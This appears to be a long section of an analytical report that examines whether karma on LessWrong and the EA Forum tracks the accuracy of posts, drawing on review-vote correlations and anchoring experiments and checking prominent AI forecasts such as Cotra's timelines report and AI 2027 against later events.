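Confidence can be informative too, when it is about a specific claim. Banerjee, Rocklage and colleagues (2026), in *Confident judgments of (mis)information veracity are more, rather than less, accurate*, had 503 people judge news headlines. A judgment was more likely to be right when the participant was confident in it, but people who were confident in their abilities in general were more likely to be wrong. The second finding fits the hedgehogs, who were sure of themselves on almost every question. Together, the findings are another reason to look for authors whose confidence varies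 from claim to claim.

### Which field is most like the AI forums

| Field | When the answer arrives | Who decides what is popular | What they risk | Popularity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political experts | Months to a decade or more | Editors and audiences | Very little | Mildly negative |
| Baseball | Mostly within days | Twitter users | Nothing much | Slightly positive |
| Investment tips | Weeks | Amateur investors | Their savings | Negative |
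| Secure code | Often after an attack, or never | Programmers | Their users' data | No clear relation |
| Research findings | Years, if anyone repeats the study | Researchers | Some reputation | Negative |

Fast feedback may help a little, since baseball is the only field where accuracy seems to have attracted any followers, but even there confidence mattered more. In the laboratory, by contrast, people who learned for free how good their adviser was showed no reliable preference for confident advisers. But they had only one adviser and one task, while a baseball fan sees a whole season of tweets and may forget many of them. High stakes did not help either, since investors who could lose money followed the worse advisers. Expertise did not help researchers, who gave more citations to findings that failed to replicate. However, the five fields differ in too many ways for this comparison to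 show the separate effects of feedback, stakes and expertise.

Of these fields, political commentary is closest in subject to AI strategy. Tetlock's experts also had to forecast what governments would do, sometimes years ahead, with few similar cases to learn from. But audiences and television producers made them famous, whereas many voters on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum know the subject and have read the argument they vote on.

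Research citations are the closest overall match to forum votes on AI strategy. In both cases, the readers are often specialists, the texts are long, surprising claims get attention, and most claims are never clearly tested. If the comparison holds, forum readers may be able to spot doubtful claims and still upvote the posts that contain them. But researchers cite papers they need for their own work, over years, while a forum reader can vote in a second.

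### Whether votes do better when voters can check

These may be unfair tests of votes, because nobody could see the accuracy when they voted, followed or cited. Votes might work well on questions that readers can check. Stack Overflow should be the best place to test this, since a programmer can run an answer in a few minutes.

The certificate answers suggest that checking affects votes, but only on the points voters can check. According to Fischer and colleagues, many people voted for the code because it was simple and fixed the error, and it did fix the error. Those votes carried no information about security, which takes special knowledge to judge. A cleaner test would compare the scores of answers whose code runs with the scores of answers whose code doesn't. Without such a test, it is plausible that votes are reliable for checkable claims, but the support is only indirect.

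Forum readers might upvote a post about the testing law because it describes the bill accurately, and later readers may take its score as support for the six-month delay, even though nobody has checked that part. An honest author who describes the bill accurately is perhaps more likely to have thought carefully about the delay too, but this doesn't guarantee it, since the programmers who posted code that accepted every certificate also got the visible part right.

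Some forecasting websites let users upvote the reasons behind each other's predictions. Comparing those upvotes with the forecasters' later scores would be closer to studying votes on AI forums than any of these studies, because users vote on an argument before the answer is known. Sites with enough results can also identify good forecasters without votes. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise an organiser with plenty of resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that will be settled within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%, but few writers on AI strategy have made 100 predictions that could be scored.

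## Forum votes compared with later judgments

Nobody appears to have checked a large sample of forum posts about AI against later events to see whether the posts with more votes were more accurate. Several people have instead compared posts' karma with what readers thought of them a year or more later. The two usually agree to some extent, but readers can be wrong later in the same ways they were at first.

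### Karma and the first annual review

LessWrong's first annual review covered posts from 2018. Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote. Pace reports in *2018 Review* that 59 of the 430 eligible users voted, on 75 posts. A reader used the published totals to calculate a correlation of 0.355 between a post's karma and its review votes.

A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no straight-line relation, and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. If both measures follow a bell curve, and someone picks two posts at random, the chance that the post with more karma also did better in the review is

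1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. For 0.355 this gives 62%, compared with 50% if karma and review votes were unrelated. With only 75 posts, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.54, or 54% to 68% by the same formula. These percentages are approximate, because karma doesn't follow a bell curve. A few posts have several times as much as the rest.

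One post finished the review at −140, apparently because voters objected to its author. Without that post, the correlation is 0.425, or 64%. A single post can easily move the correlation, and reviewers sometimes vote on something other than the text.

Another reader looked at a plot of the data and thought the relation faded above about 150 karma. They suggested that very popular posts attract further upvotes just because they are popular, so their extra karma doesn't reflect their value. This is possible, but few posts were in that range, and someone else thought the pattern held except for three outliers. The voting rules may also have inflated the scores of popular posts from the first half of the year, because until June 2018 every vote counted at the voter's full strength.

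Two other features of the data bias the correlation in opposite directions. People can only vote for posts they have read, and they are more likely to have read posts with high karma, so exposure accounts for part of the correlation. But a post with little karma reached the final vote only if somebody thought it deserved a second look, so the data leave out the forgettable ones, which would have strengthened the correlation.

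LessWrong's staff also reported little correlation between karma and review votes in the following year's review, when 88 people voted on 116 posts. They were pleased, because the review would not have been worth the effort if it had merely reproduced the karma ranking. But the low correlation also makes karma a poor predictor of how the community will later judge a post.

### The reviews of 2022 to 2024

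More recent reviews cover more posts and have more voters. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, lists each year's posts by karma, so anyone can compare the top of that list with the 50 posts that did best in the review.

| Year of posts | Posts published | Posts that got through the review stage | Of the 50 with most karma, number in the review's top 50 | Of the 10 with most karma, number in the review's top 50 |
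|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5,330 | 168 | 31 | 9 |
| 2023 | 6,264 | 209 | 25 | 8 |
| 2024 | 4,826 | 196 | 19 | 3 |

The figures for posts published and reviewed come from *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* and *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*.

Karma helps predict which posts the review will rank highly. Of the 50 posts from 2024 with the most karma, 38% reached the review's top 50, compared with about 0.6% of all the others. Karma is much less useful for choosing among posts that are already popular. According to *The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars For 86 Cents*, 364 posts from 2024 had at least 100 karma, so at most about 14% of them could reach the top 50. Someone who read only the 50 posts with the most karma would have missed 31 of the review's top 50.

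A post can do very well in the review without being near the top by karma. In *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, first place went to a post about keeping AI systems safe even if they try to subvert their developers' controls. That post is not among the year's 50 highest by karma on GreaterWrong. The post with the most karma that year, about strange strings of text that confuse language models, came 19th in the review.

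The overlap shrank each year, and the fall from 31 to 19 is too large to explain easily by chance. Part of the reason may be the kind of post that was popular in 2024. The three with the most karma on GreaterWrong's list were LessWrong's own fundraising appeal, an album of songs and an archive of OpenAI emails. Readers may have been right both to upvote all three at the time and to leave them out of the year's best writing later. *The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars For 86 Cents* predicted this outcome for the fundraiser, a joke about an asteroid company and the news of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's death. None of those posts is among the winners LessWrong displays. A popular post's absence from the top 50 is therefore not evidence that it was wrong.

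The overlap is probably a little too high in every year, because GreaterWrong's karma totals date from after the reviews. A post that did well in a review may have gained readers and upvotes as a result.

### Two comparisons on the EA Forum

In the EA Forum's Decade Review, users scored older posts from −9 to +9 for how valuable they had been. Nathan Young's *Karma Police* compared the rankings of the top 150 posts in the review with their positions in the Forum's karma ranking, which the site adjusts because older posts had fewer readers to vote for them. The correlation was 0.47. If both measures followed bell curves, the post with more karma would also be the one rated higher in the review in about 66% of random pairs.

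That correlation depends heavily on an assumed karma rank for more than half of the 150 reviewed posts. Young had collected only the top 371 posts by karma, so he gave every reviewed post outside that group a rank of 1,000, though some may have been 400th and others 3,000th. The sample also leaves out any post that had high karma but did badly in the review, so the calculation can identify underrated posts but not overrated ones.

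Young called his own work mediocre and concluded that karma earned a passing grade. He also doubted that the Decade Review was a perfect standard, because there were too many posts for anyone to read and some very influential books and podcasts were missing from the results.

Another EA Forum user compared karma with an outside estimate of impact instead of a community vote. Nuño Sempere, a researcher who estimates the value of projects, had evaluated the first ten winners of a Forum prize. He gave a range for each one's impact in "quality-adjusted research papers", a unit in which a short post can count as a small fraction of a good paper. For eight of the posts, the correlation between karma and the midpoint of Sempere's range was about 0.4. Using the logarithm, square root or square of karma made little difference.

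With eight posts, a correlation this large would turn up about 30% of the time even if karma and impact were unrelated (p about 0.3). The data are consistent with a correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. All eight posts had won a prize, so the comparison can't show how karma relates to impact among ordinary posts. The fitted line also implied that a particularly valuable paper was worth 475 karma, whereas the user who did the calculation thought about 10,000 would be more reasonable.

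### Why a later vote is not a test of truth

Even if the correlations between karma and review votes are accurate, they don't show whether either one reflects how correct a post is. Suppose karma and review votes each have a correlation of 0.6 with correctness and are otherwise unrelated. The correlation between them will be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, almost exactly the figure for 2018. The same calculation gives 0.36 if neither is related to correctness but each has a correlation of 0.6 with how well a post fits the community's taste.

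A post's karma and its review result can agree for reasons unrelated to whether the post is correct. Many of the same people cast both votes, and in the 2024 review LessWrong weighted each person's review votes by the strength of their strong vote. A user with 10,000 karma therefore has extra influence over both a post's karma and its review result.

Reviewers can also see the karma, and some use it. One reviewer of the 2024 posts wrote that they would not normally have voted for one post, because its advice seemed obvious, but did because it had 241 upvotes and several people had commented. This may be a sensible way to judge whether advice is useful to others, but the review then partly repeats the first vote.

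LessWrong's staff originally planned to ask separately which posts seemed useful and which seemed sound, but the published results of the first review gave each post a single total. A team member later worried that the vote had felt more like a ranking by prestige than by truth or usefulness. The team member thought that prestige on LessWrong mostly follows those qualities, but wanted to ask about them separately in future.

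A high rank in the review doesn't show that a post is correct. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in one post that AI is very likely to destroy humanity, and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed parts of that argument in another. The two posts had the most karma of any that year and finished first and third in *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, though they can't both be right where they disagree. Voters evidently thought both were worth reading, which is reasonable but doesn't help anyone decide which is right.

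The result also depends on who votes. In the review of 2020's posts, a tool for estimating the risk of catching COVID won easily among all users, while Alignment Forum members ranked a draft report on AI timelines first by a wide margin.

Votes in a review can also be tactical. In the first review, a voter who gave ten votes to each of five posts used all 500 of their points. If there were 50 posts, the voter could have had the same effect on the ranking with only 450 points, by giving nine votes to each of those five and minus one to each of the other 45. The user who pointed this out had lowered all their own votes partly for this reason, but doubted that anyone else had.

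Some reviewers check facts. One who works on a reproductive technique found the biology in a post about human enhancement largely accurate, but said that one claim about what scientists could already do had been premature. Readers can learn much more about whether a post is right from a review like this than from the vote total. Few reviewers can do the same for posts on AI strategy, because so many of the claims are still unresolved a year or two later.

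### Planted votes and comments

If votes influence later votes, some posts will end up with high karma through luck. Muchnik and colleagues (2013) tested this on a social news site by giving some items an early rating at random. Their summary, quoted in full in gwern's *LW anchoring experiment*, reports that a positive early rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average. Users tended to correct negative early ratings. The upward effect depended on the topic and on whether people were viewing the opinions of friends or enemies.

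An effect of 25% matters most where scores are close together. The post in 50th place on GreaterWrong's list for 2024 had 267 karma. With 25% more, it would have had about 334 and been in 26th place, still far below the top post's 612. If LessWrong's readers behave the same way, early luck could easily decide which of two good posts stays on the front page longer, but it could not by itself turn an ordinary post into one of the year's most popular.

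In a small trial on LessWrong, gwern planted comments claiming that their author had upvoted or downvoted the post, but the account behind them did not vote. A month later, the eight posts with a favourable comment had an average of 44 karma, and the nine with an unfavourable one had 21. If the comments had no effect, a difference in rank at least this large would occur about 11% of the time. One post with a favourable comment had 120 karma. Excluding it lowers that group's average to 33 and raises the 11% to about 20%.

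gwern still counted the results as some evidence of an effect, but the estimate is too uncertain to say how much a first comment matters. Readers also treated the two kinds of comment differently. The unfavourable ones averaged about −6 karma and the favourable ones about zero, although both were equally empty. Readers who objected to the lazy criticism may have discounted it, or even voted the post up to compensate.

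Neither experiment tested whether early votes make later readers' judgments less accurate. Those readers could just as well follow a good first judgment as a bad one.

### Popular posts with bad reasoning

The alignment researcher whose warning opened this debate makes the most direct criticism of karma as a sign of accuracy. Once or twice a month, the researcher sees a highly upvoted post whose reasoning seems basically wrong, in a way that its author could have noticed with what they already knew. The researcher listed examples from LessWrong and the EA Forum, sorted by how clear the mistakes were.

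In 2024 about 30 LessWrong posts a month had at least 100 karma, so one or two bad ones a month would be a small share. But the researcher surely does not read all of them, and was writing about two sites. The true share could be much higher. Nobody else scored the examples, although an expert's verdicts can also be tested. One reader objected that a criticism on the researcher's list relied on the claim that news articles have little to do with the truth, and asked for data. The researcher had checked articles personally but had no collection that would convince anyone else.

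Commenters disagreed about why voters reward bad reasoning. One thought that people should not upvote a badly argued post even if they like the conclusion. The researcher replied that most voters probably don't notice mistakes in the reasoning, and gave as evidence that a post's karma sometimes starts to fall after the researcher explains what is wrong with it. This is encouraging, since voters who only cared about the conclusion would have no reason to change their behaviour. But the researcher had not kept track of how often this happened, and some posts lose karma anyway as less enthusiastic readers arrive.

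A post's high karma may not be a problem if comments can correct its errors. In a discussion of errors in LessWrong posts, one participant argued that an upvote means only that the voter is glad somebody published the post, and upvoted the post they were disagreeing with. Objections often appear in the comments and can be popular too. In one example, the critical comment had one more point than the post. The participant suggested treating a post as more reliable if it has high karma and no serious criticism in the comments.

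This is a good rule if competent critics read most popular posts and have time to reply, but the researcher says they don't. Writing a careful objection takes a lot of work, and for the clearest examples, the researcher doubted that anyone else would have made the same points. A lack of criticism may therefore just mean that the few people who could see the flaw didn't have time to reply.

Several people suggested ways to attract more criticism. One suggestion was to give a vote two or three times the weight if the voter explained it in a comment. Another was to mark any post that has less karma than one of its comments, or to pay the commenter $1,000. These ideas would help readers find objections, though they could also attract objections that are merely popular. Another participant recommends reading a post and writing down a reaction before looking at the comments. If somebody else has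 independently made the same criticism, the reader can be more confident in it.

### Topics everyone can discuss

Karma also depends on how many people feel able to vote. According to EA Forum staff, each reader is interested in a few specialist subjects, such as forecasting or animal welfare, but nearly all readers are interested in the EA community. A post about the community therefore reaches more potential voters.

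Because most votes are upvotes, a larger audience usually means more karma, even if readers like the post less. If all votes count equally, a post with 50 upvotes and 30 downvotes gets the same score as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes, although everyone who voted on the second liked it. A commenter suggested taking the percentage of upvotes into account, but noted that this would lower the ranking of controversial posts, some of which deserve attention.

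The staff also worried about the effect on authors. Someone who writes about a problem with medical trials may get a little appreciation and a few questions. If the same person then writes a quick note about the site's font and gets a lot of karma, they may conclude that the community cares more about fonts.

Almost any reader can have an opinion on whether governments should regulate AI, but few can judge whether a testing law sets the right threshold for which models must be tested. An essay on whether to regulate will probably get more votes than an equally good one on the threshold, even if the threshold determines whether the law works. Readers can still use karma to compare two essays on the same question, because this bias is smaller there.

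In the EA Forum's first months with agreement votes on comments, a user found that comments with high karma usually had high agreement scores too, as another user had predicted. Agreement votes might otherwise have helped to separate popularity from accuracy. The pattern could mean that people upvote whatever they agree with, or that good comments persuade their readers. A third participant gave a simpler explanation: comments with more readers get more votes of both kinds.

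A few comments were exceptions, with strong agreement and low karma, which shows that some voters do use the two buttons differently. But the comments with the highest agreement scores all defended the movement or its leaders against criticism, mostly in heated discussions, and none was about the movement's main work. A high agreement score may therefore reflect which side most readers were on as much as the quality of the comment.

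### Proposals for a better ranking

Young thinks karma ranks posts too much by consensus, because most voters are not experts on a given subject and reward what they can follow. He considered the objection that karma only needs to measure popularity, but he thinks the important question is whether another ranking would give readers posts they would later consider more valuable. He scored several options out of ten.

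| Proposal | Ease | Closeness to an ideal ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Count only votes from about 50 chosen users | 10 | 7 |
| Forecast the results of the next review | 10 | 9 |
| Lower the ranking of community posts | 10 | 5 |
| Train a machine-learning system | 0 | 6.5 |
| Let readers choose whose votes they see | 2 | 8 |
| Count only votes from the most-followed users | 2 | 8.5 |
| Divide the site into subforums | 0 | 6 to 9 |
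| Let people buy and sell credit for a post's impact | 0 | 10 |

The scores are Young's guesses, and he had no data on how any of these rankings would perform. He also estimated that a better ranking could be worth about $9 million a year by directing money better, with a 90% range from a loss of $9 million to a gain of $250 million. A commenter pointed out that the software had misread one of his assumptions. The corrected version gave an average gain of $8 million, but an even chance of almost no benefit. Young accepted the correction.

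LessWrong has made some attempt to forecast its next annual review. An earlier prototype ranked entries in an essay contest by market prices (*Forum ranking system prototype cause prioritsation contest*). *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages* (kave, 2024) explains the markets that LessWrong then introduced for the review. When a post reaches 100 karma, a program opens a market on Manifold, a prediction market site, on whether the post will finish in the review's top 50. People bet with play money, and the price starts at 14%.

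*The LessWrong Team Was Selling Dollars For 86 Cents* found many of the markets still at exactly 14% because nobody had traded, including markets on jokes and obituaries that had almost no chance of succeeding. A bet on such a post failing cost 86 units of play money and would almost certainly pay out 100. Readers can learn from an untraded market only that the post has passed 100 karma, which they already knew.

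A simpler correction is to look for posts that readers valued more than their karma suggests. The EA Forum's staff asked users to mark the most valuable posts of 2022. *Posts from 2022 you thought were valuable or underrated* then ranked the posts by the number of marks divided by karma raised to the power of 1.5. A post with 100 karma and five marks scores 0.005, while one with 25 karma and two marks scores 0.016 and ranks higher. This gives neglected posts another chance, but the formula favours low-karma posts so strongly that marks from two of the writer's friends could put one near the top.

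### Separating prose from everything else

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of good prose. A post's karma also depends on its subject, its author's reputation, when it came out and how many people agreed with it. The later judges may also like good writing as much as the first voters did. One reviewer of the 2024 posts gave a post four points and commented that it was beautifully written, and another mentioned as a bonus that an essay was a pleasure to read. If style raises both karma and review votes, the two will agree more closely without either being more accurate.

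A study could start with several hundred existing posts on AI strategy, both popular and unpopular. One group would extract the claims that events have since proved true or false and score them without seeing the original prose, the author's name or the karma. A second group would rate the writing without knowing which claims had come true. Researchers could then test whether better-written posts got more karma than equally accurate posts on similar subjects by similarly well-known authors.

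Even then, better writers might differ from others in unmeasured ways, so an experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could collect unpublished drafts, some with sound arguments and some with a serious mistake that specialists had identified. An editor would write a rough and a polished version of each, with the same claims, evidence and expressions of confidence, and the specialists would confirm that the content matched. Each forum member would read one version, chosen at random and shown without an author's name or a score, then vote as usual and estimate how likely the main claim was to be true.

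Polishing the prose would be harmful if it raised votes for mistaken drafts as much as for sound ones, and helpful if it made mistakes easier to see. Feld and colleagues found an effect of 0.20 standard deviations among economists. If the effect on forum readers were about as large, detecting it for a single draft would take about 390 readers of each version. Detecting a difference of that size between the effects on sound and mistaken drafts would take about four times as many readers in all, and the researchers would need many drafts to be sure that the result did not depend on a few of them. LessWrong's 2024 review had 363 voters, so the study would probably have to recruit from several forums or ask each member to read several drafts.

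## Popular AI forecasts and arguments checked against events

Readers can now begin to check some of the best-known writing on AI strategy against events. A fair check has to use works chosen for their prominence, because choosing them by how they turned out would decide the result in advance. The four that stand out are Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 story about the years up to 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 argument that AI is likely to kill everyone, and AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025. This selection method isn't perfect, since Kokotajlo's story is probably famous partly because it seemed accurate.

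### A cautious report with one badly wrong number

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra, then a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, told readers that her estimates were "very much in flux" and might contain errors, and asked them not to spread the main charts on Facebook or Twitter. The report is 169 pages long and comes with a computer model whose inputs readers can change. Alignment Forum members and voters with at least 1,000 karma both ranked it first in the review of 2020's posts. A copy on the EA Forum got only 35 points.

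Cotra wanted to know when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation this would take with 2020 methods, using biological comparisons such as the amount a human brain performs while growing up. She then reduced that figure over time as methods improved, and compared it with how much computation developers could buy as chips got cheaper and budgets grew. *Biological Anchors*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports that she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

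Nobody can score those probabilities yet, but some of the inputs can be checked. Alexander checked them in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), and a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes the main passage. He found that Cotra was close on chip prices and company spending but badly wrong on algorithmic progress, which is how fast better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She assumed about 30% a year, and Alexander puts the real figure at 200%. Over five years, the same computation would go 3.7 times as far at 30% a year and 243 times as far at 200%.

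Her figure came mainly from a study of one image-recognition task that was already easy by 2020, and later research found much faster progress on harder tasks. She had said that figure was the input she was least sure of. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040, and LessWrong readers gave her post explaining the change 294 karma, so they were willing to reward a correction.

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that comparisons with biology could not show when engineers would succeed, and that Cotra's dates were too late. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) concludes that she was wrong and he was right. Her dates do look too late, as he argued. But he gave few numbers to check, and the clearest was an even bet on 2030 that he did not make entirely seriously.

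He was less clearly right about the cause. Alexander blames one bad input, which someone could replace without changing the biological comparisons. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* blames the method. One of Cotra's comparisons used all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution, more than 90% of it by nematode worms. Alexander argued that this extreme comparison hardly matters because an equally extreme one at the other end cancels it out. The critic replied that two absurd estimates are a reason to doubt the ones in between.

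Alternatively, social pressure may have determined the answer before the modelling began. A commenter who suspected this noted that Cotra's 2022 revision made about five changes, all of which moved the date earlier, and that she credited them mostly to further thought and conversation. Alexander was not persuaded, because only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed when she wrote, so she had little room to pick a convenient figure. Both were guessing at Cotra's motives, and the commenter admitted that the suspicion is hard to disprove.

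Another weakness seems to have gone unnoticed for years. Cotra estimated how far AI methods lagged behind the brain by comparing other technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on Scott Alexander's blog, pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given a very similar answer 20 years earlier or later, so they were weak evidence about AI in 2020. Alexander wrote in *Open Thread 422* that he had not heard this before and asked whether everyone had missed it. If so, the specialists who voted the report into first place overlooked a weak step in a document they had read more closely than almost anything else on the subject.

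Voters may have been endorsing the report's framework rather than its 2052 forecast. Kokotajlo called the report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines, but said in the same comment that its estimate of the computation required was too high. He changed the inputs and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky thought this showed that people start with a date they like and then look for inputs to match. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his mind. First place seems a reasonable reward for a framework that other forecasters could correct and reuse, but a reader who took the ranking as support for 2052 would have been misled.

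### A story that mostly came true

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) as a history of the future. He described 2022, then described 2023 assuming his account of 2022 was right, and so on to 2026. He warned readers that he had made a lot of it up and fully expected reality to diverge from it quickly. He also challenged anyone who later held the mistakes against him to produce an equally detailed and more accurate story of their own from 2021.

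*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) scored 35 predictions from the first three years:

| Year described | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Of the 35 predictions scored, 19 were right, 9 were partly right or unclear, and 7 were wrong. The scorer spent about an hour judging them, mostly by intuition. Some predictions were vague, such as "The hype is building", while others were specific, such as one that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. The scorer had the impression that technical claims did better than claims about society.

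A detailed story is almost certain to contain mistakes. If each of 35 claims independently had an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be about 0.04%, and the expected number right would be 28. Kokotajlo got only 19 right, but he was writing more than a year before ChatGPT came out and never said that each claim was 80% likely.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through Daniel Kokotajlo's whole forecast with him. Kokotajlo had predicted that in 2025 developers would get better answers by letting models work for longer instead of just making them bigger, and that in 2026 AI assistants would finally become useful. Both happened. He had also expected a flood of AI propaganda and separate internets for rival political camps. He told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, though he was unsure how much covert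 propaganda there is. He also overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories, and thought he had been lucky to get some of the exact years right.

Kokotajlo predicted that by the end of 2025, at least one LessWrong post with more than 100 karma would turn out to be mostly the work of an AI. He and Collier both thought this had not happened. But at least one LessWrong author has published popular posts written with substantial help from a model, so the prediction may have come true without either of them knowing, depending on the dates and on what counts as "mostly".

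The story's reputation became stronger than its score of 19 out of 35, though that score is impressive. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo, "He got it all right," then took this back in the next line and listed several exceptions, including the propaganda. Alexander was helping to launch a new scenario that he had written with Kokotajlo, and the earlier success was part of the case for reading it.

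Some LessWrong users have wondered whether well-informed people in 2021 would have found the story a slightly boring default. Kokotajlo's description of his method partly supports this suspicion, since he says he just asked what the obvious next step would be for existing technology. That would make his foresight less impressive, but the story would still be as useful to readers, most of whom were not following the technology closely and could not have worked out the next step themselves.

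### An argument that events have not tested

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) won LessWrong's review for its year. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can. The post is unhedged and unpolished. Yudkowsky begins by admitting that he has tried and failed several times to write a well-organised version and is settling for a badly organised list of rants. About forty numbered points follow. Careful prose can't have won the votes, although the vivid style and Yudkowsky's status as the site's founder may have helped.

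Yudkowsky's central claim is that developers must align a sufficiently powerful AI on the first serious attempt, that nobody knows how to do so, and that failure will kill everyone. He gives no date. Both he and his critics would expect no catastrophe until somebody builds such a system, and if his forecast then came true, nobody would be alive to check it.

Readers can't check the conclusion, so they may rely on the author's record instead. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), an EA Forum post, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel examined Eliezer Yudkowsky's record and argued that people were giving his views on risk too much weight. In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive soon and cause human extinction by default. A little later, he thought his own small group had a substantial chance of building AGI by about 2010. In 2008, he expected a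 sudden leap in AI that might come from a small team without much computing power, but progress since then has depended on enormous data centres.

Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked one-sided examples. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the first of these predictions, and he has long disowned his writing from those years. The 2008 view is more relevant, because *AGI Ruin* also depends on how suddenly AI becomes dangerous. A fuller record would include his early concern about AI risk, which many more researchers now share, and his objection to Cotra's dates, which looks better today than when Garfinkel wrote. Even that record would not show whether alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky thinks.

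### A scenario with a year in its title

AI 2027 describes, month by month, how AI might become superintelligent in 2027 and then, depending on what governments do, kill everyone. It has five research appendices and code for its simulations. Nearly a million people visited its website within weeks. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), which attacks one of those appendices, got 286 points on the EA Forum.

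titotal, a computational physicist, looked at the model that forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of a top AI company's engineers much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extends a trend in AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI can complete with a given success rate. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and doubles after 4.5 months. In the faster of two possible curves, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for all the doublings is then

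4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Suppose the target is a task that takes ten working years of 2,000 hours each. An AI with a starting horizon of 15 minutes needs about 16 doublings to reach it, which take 37 months. An AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds needs about 52, which take just under 45 months. A starting horizon 60 billion times shorter therefore delays the forecast by only about eight months. According to titotal, a Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start in the published code, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026.

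titotal also found that the modellers had set the 10% figure without any uncertainty or much explanation, and that their written description of the model did not match parts of the code. The AI 2027 team had reported that hundreds of people reviewed the text, among them the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, although some of them saw only parts of it. Evidently this did not amount to a check of the code.

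Eli Lifland and other members of the team replied in December 2025 in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They paid titotal and a second critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. Correcting all of these mistakes and some smaller problems moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder in this version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The clear errors titotal found accounted for nine months of the shift in the median.

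They defended the shape of the curve by arguing that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This is a reasonable argument for some kind of acceleration, but it does not show that each doubling should take 10% less time. They now think they gave the faster curve too little weight. They also agreed that their thinking was underdeveloped when they published, and admitted that they had not tested the model against past data.

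The team then graded its own predictions for 2025. On measurable quantities such as test scores and revenue, AI had advanced at roughly 65% of the pace in the scenario. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, but the team thought this gave too much weight to computing power, the subject of 7 of them. Most of the descriptive passages held up, though the team admitted that some had been easy to predict, and one described things that were already true at publication. The team had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but put the actual lead at two months at most. The grades cover only 2025, and AI has advanced very quickly in 2026.

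None of the authors thought 2027 was the median year for superintelligence, and Alexander's announcement is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Even so, according to Longterm Wiki, media reports misrepresented the team's updated forecasts, and in January 2026 the team had to clarify publicly that it had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027.

### Scoring many forecasts at once

Taylor (2025), in *2025 in AI predictions*, judged 12 of various people's predictions about 2025. She rated one right, one partly right, and the other ten false, mostly false or likely false. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. The tenth was her own and underestimated it, because she had doubted that models would solve certain word puzzles. The correct prediction came from Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic, who said that no single system would manage more than four of a list of difficult tasks.

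She collected predictions she happened to see, and notes that people who make striking short-term claims about AI tend to expect the most from it. Her verdicts are also strict. She marked one person wrong for predicting that a freely downloadable model would match OpenAI's o3 by the third quarter of 2025, though a similar model came out in the fourth. She marked another wrong for giving a 60% chance to an event that did not happen, though this should happen to a well-calibrated forecaster fairly often.

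Benjamin Todd (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, were the furthest off, along with the public. AI experts did better but still underestimated AI, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed that before the end of July. Todd had been more optimistic than most but still greatly underestimated how well AI would do on very hard mathematics problems.

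The two scorings conflict less than they seem to, partly because they cover different forecasters. Taylor's sample includes Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and company leaders were the one group that Todd also found too optimistic. Surveys include many people who would never post a bold prediction. The direction of error can also depend on the subject. Cotra found that her forecasts for 2025 were somewhat too high on test scores and much too low on revenue.

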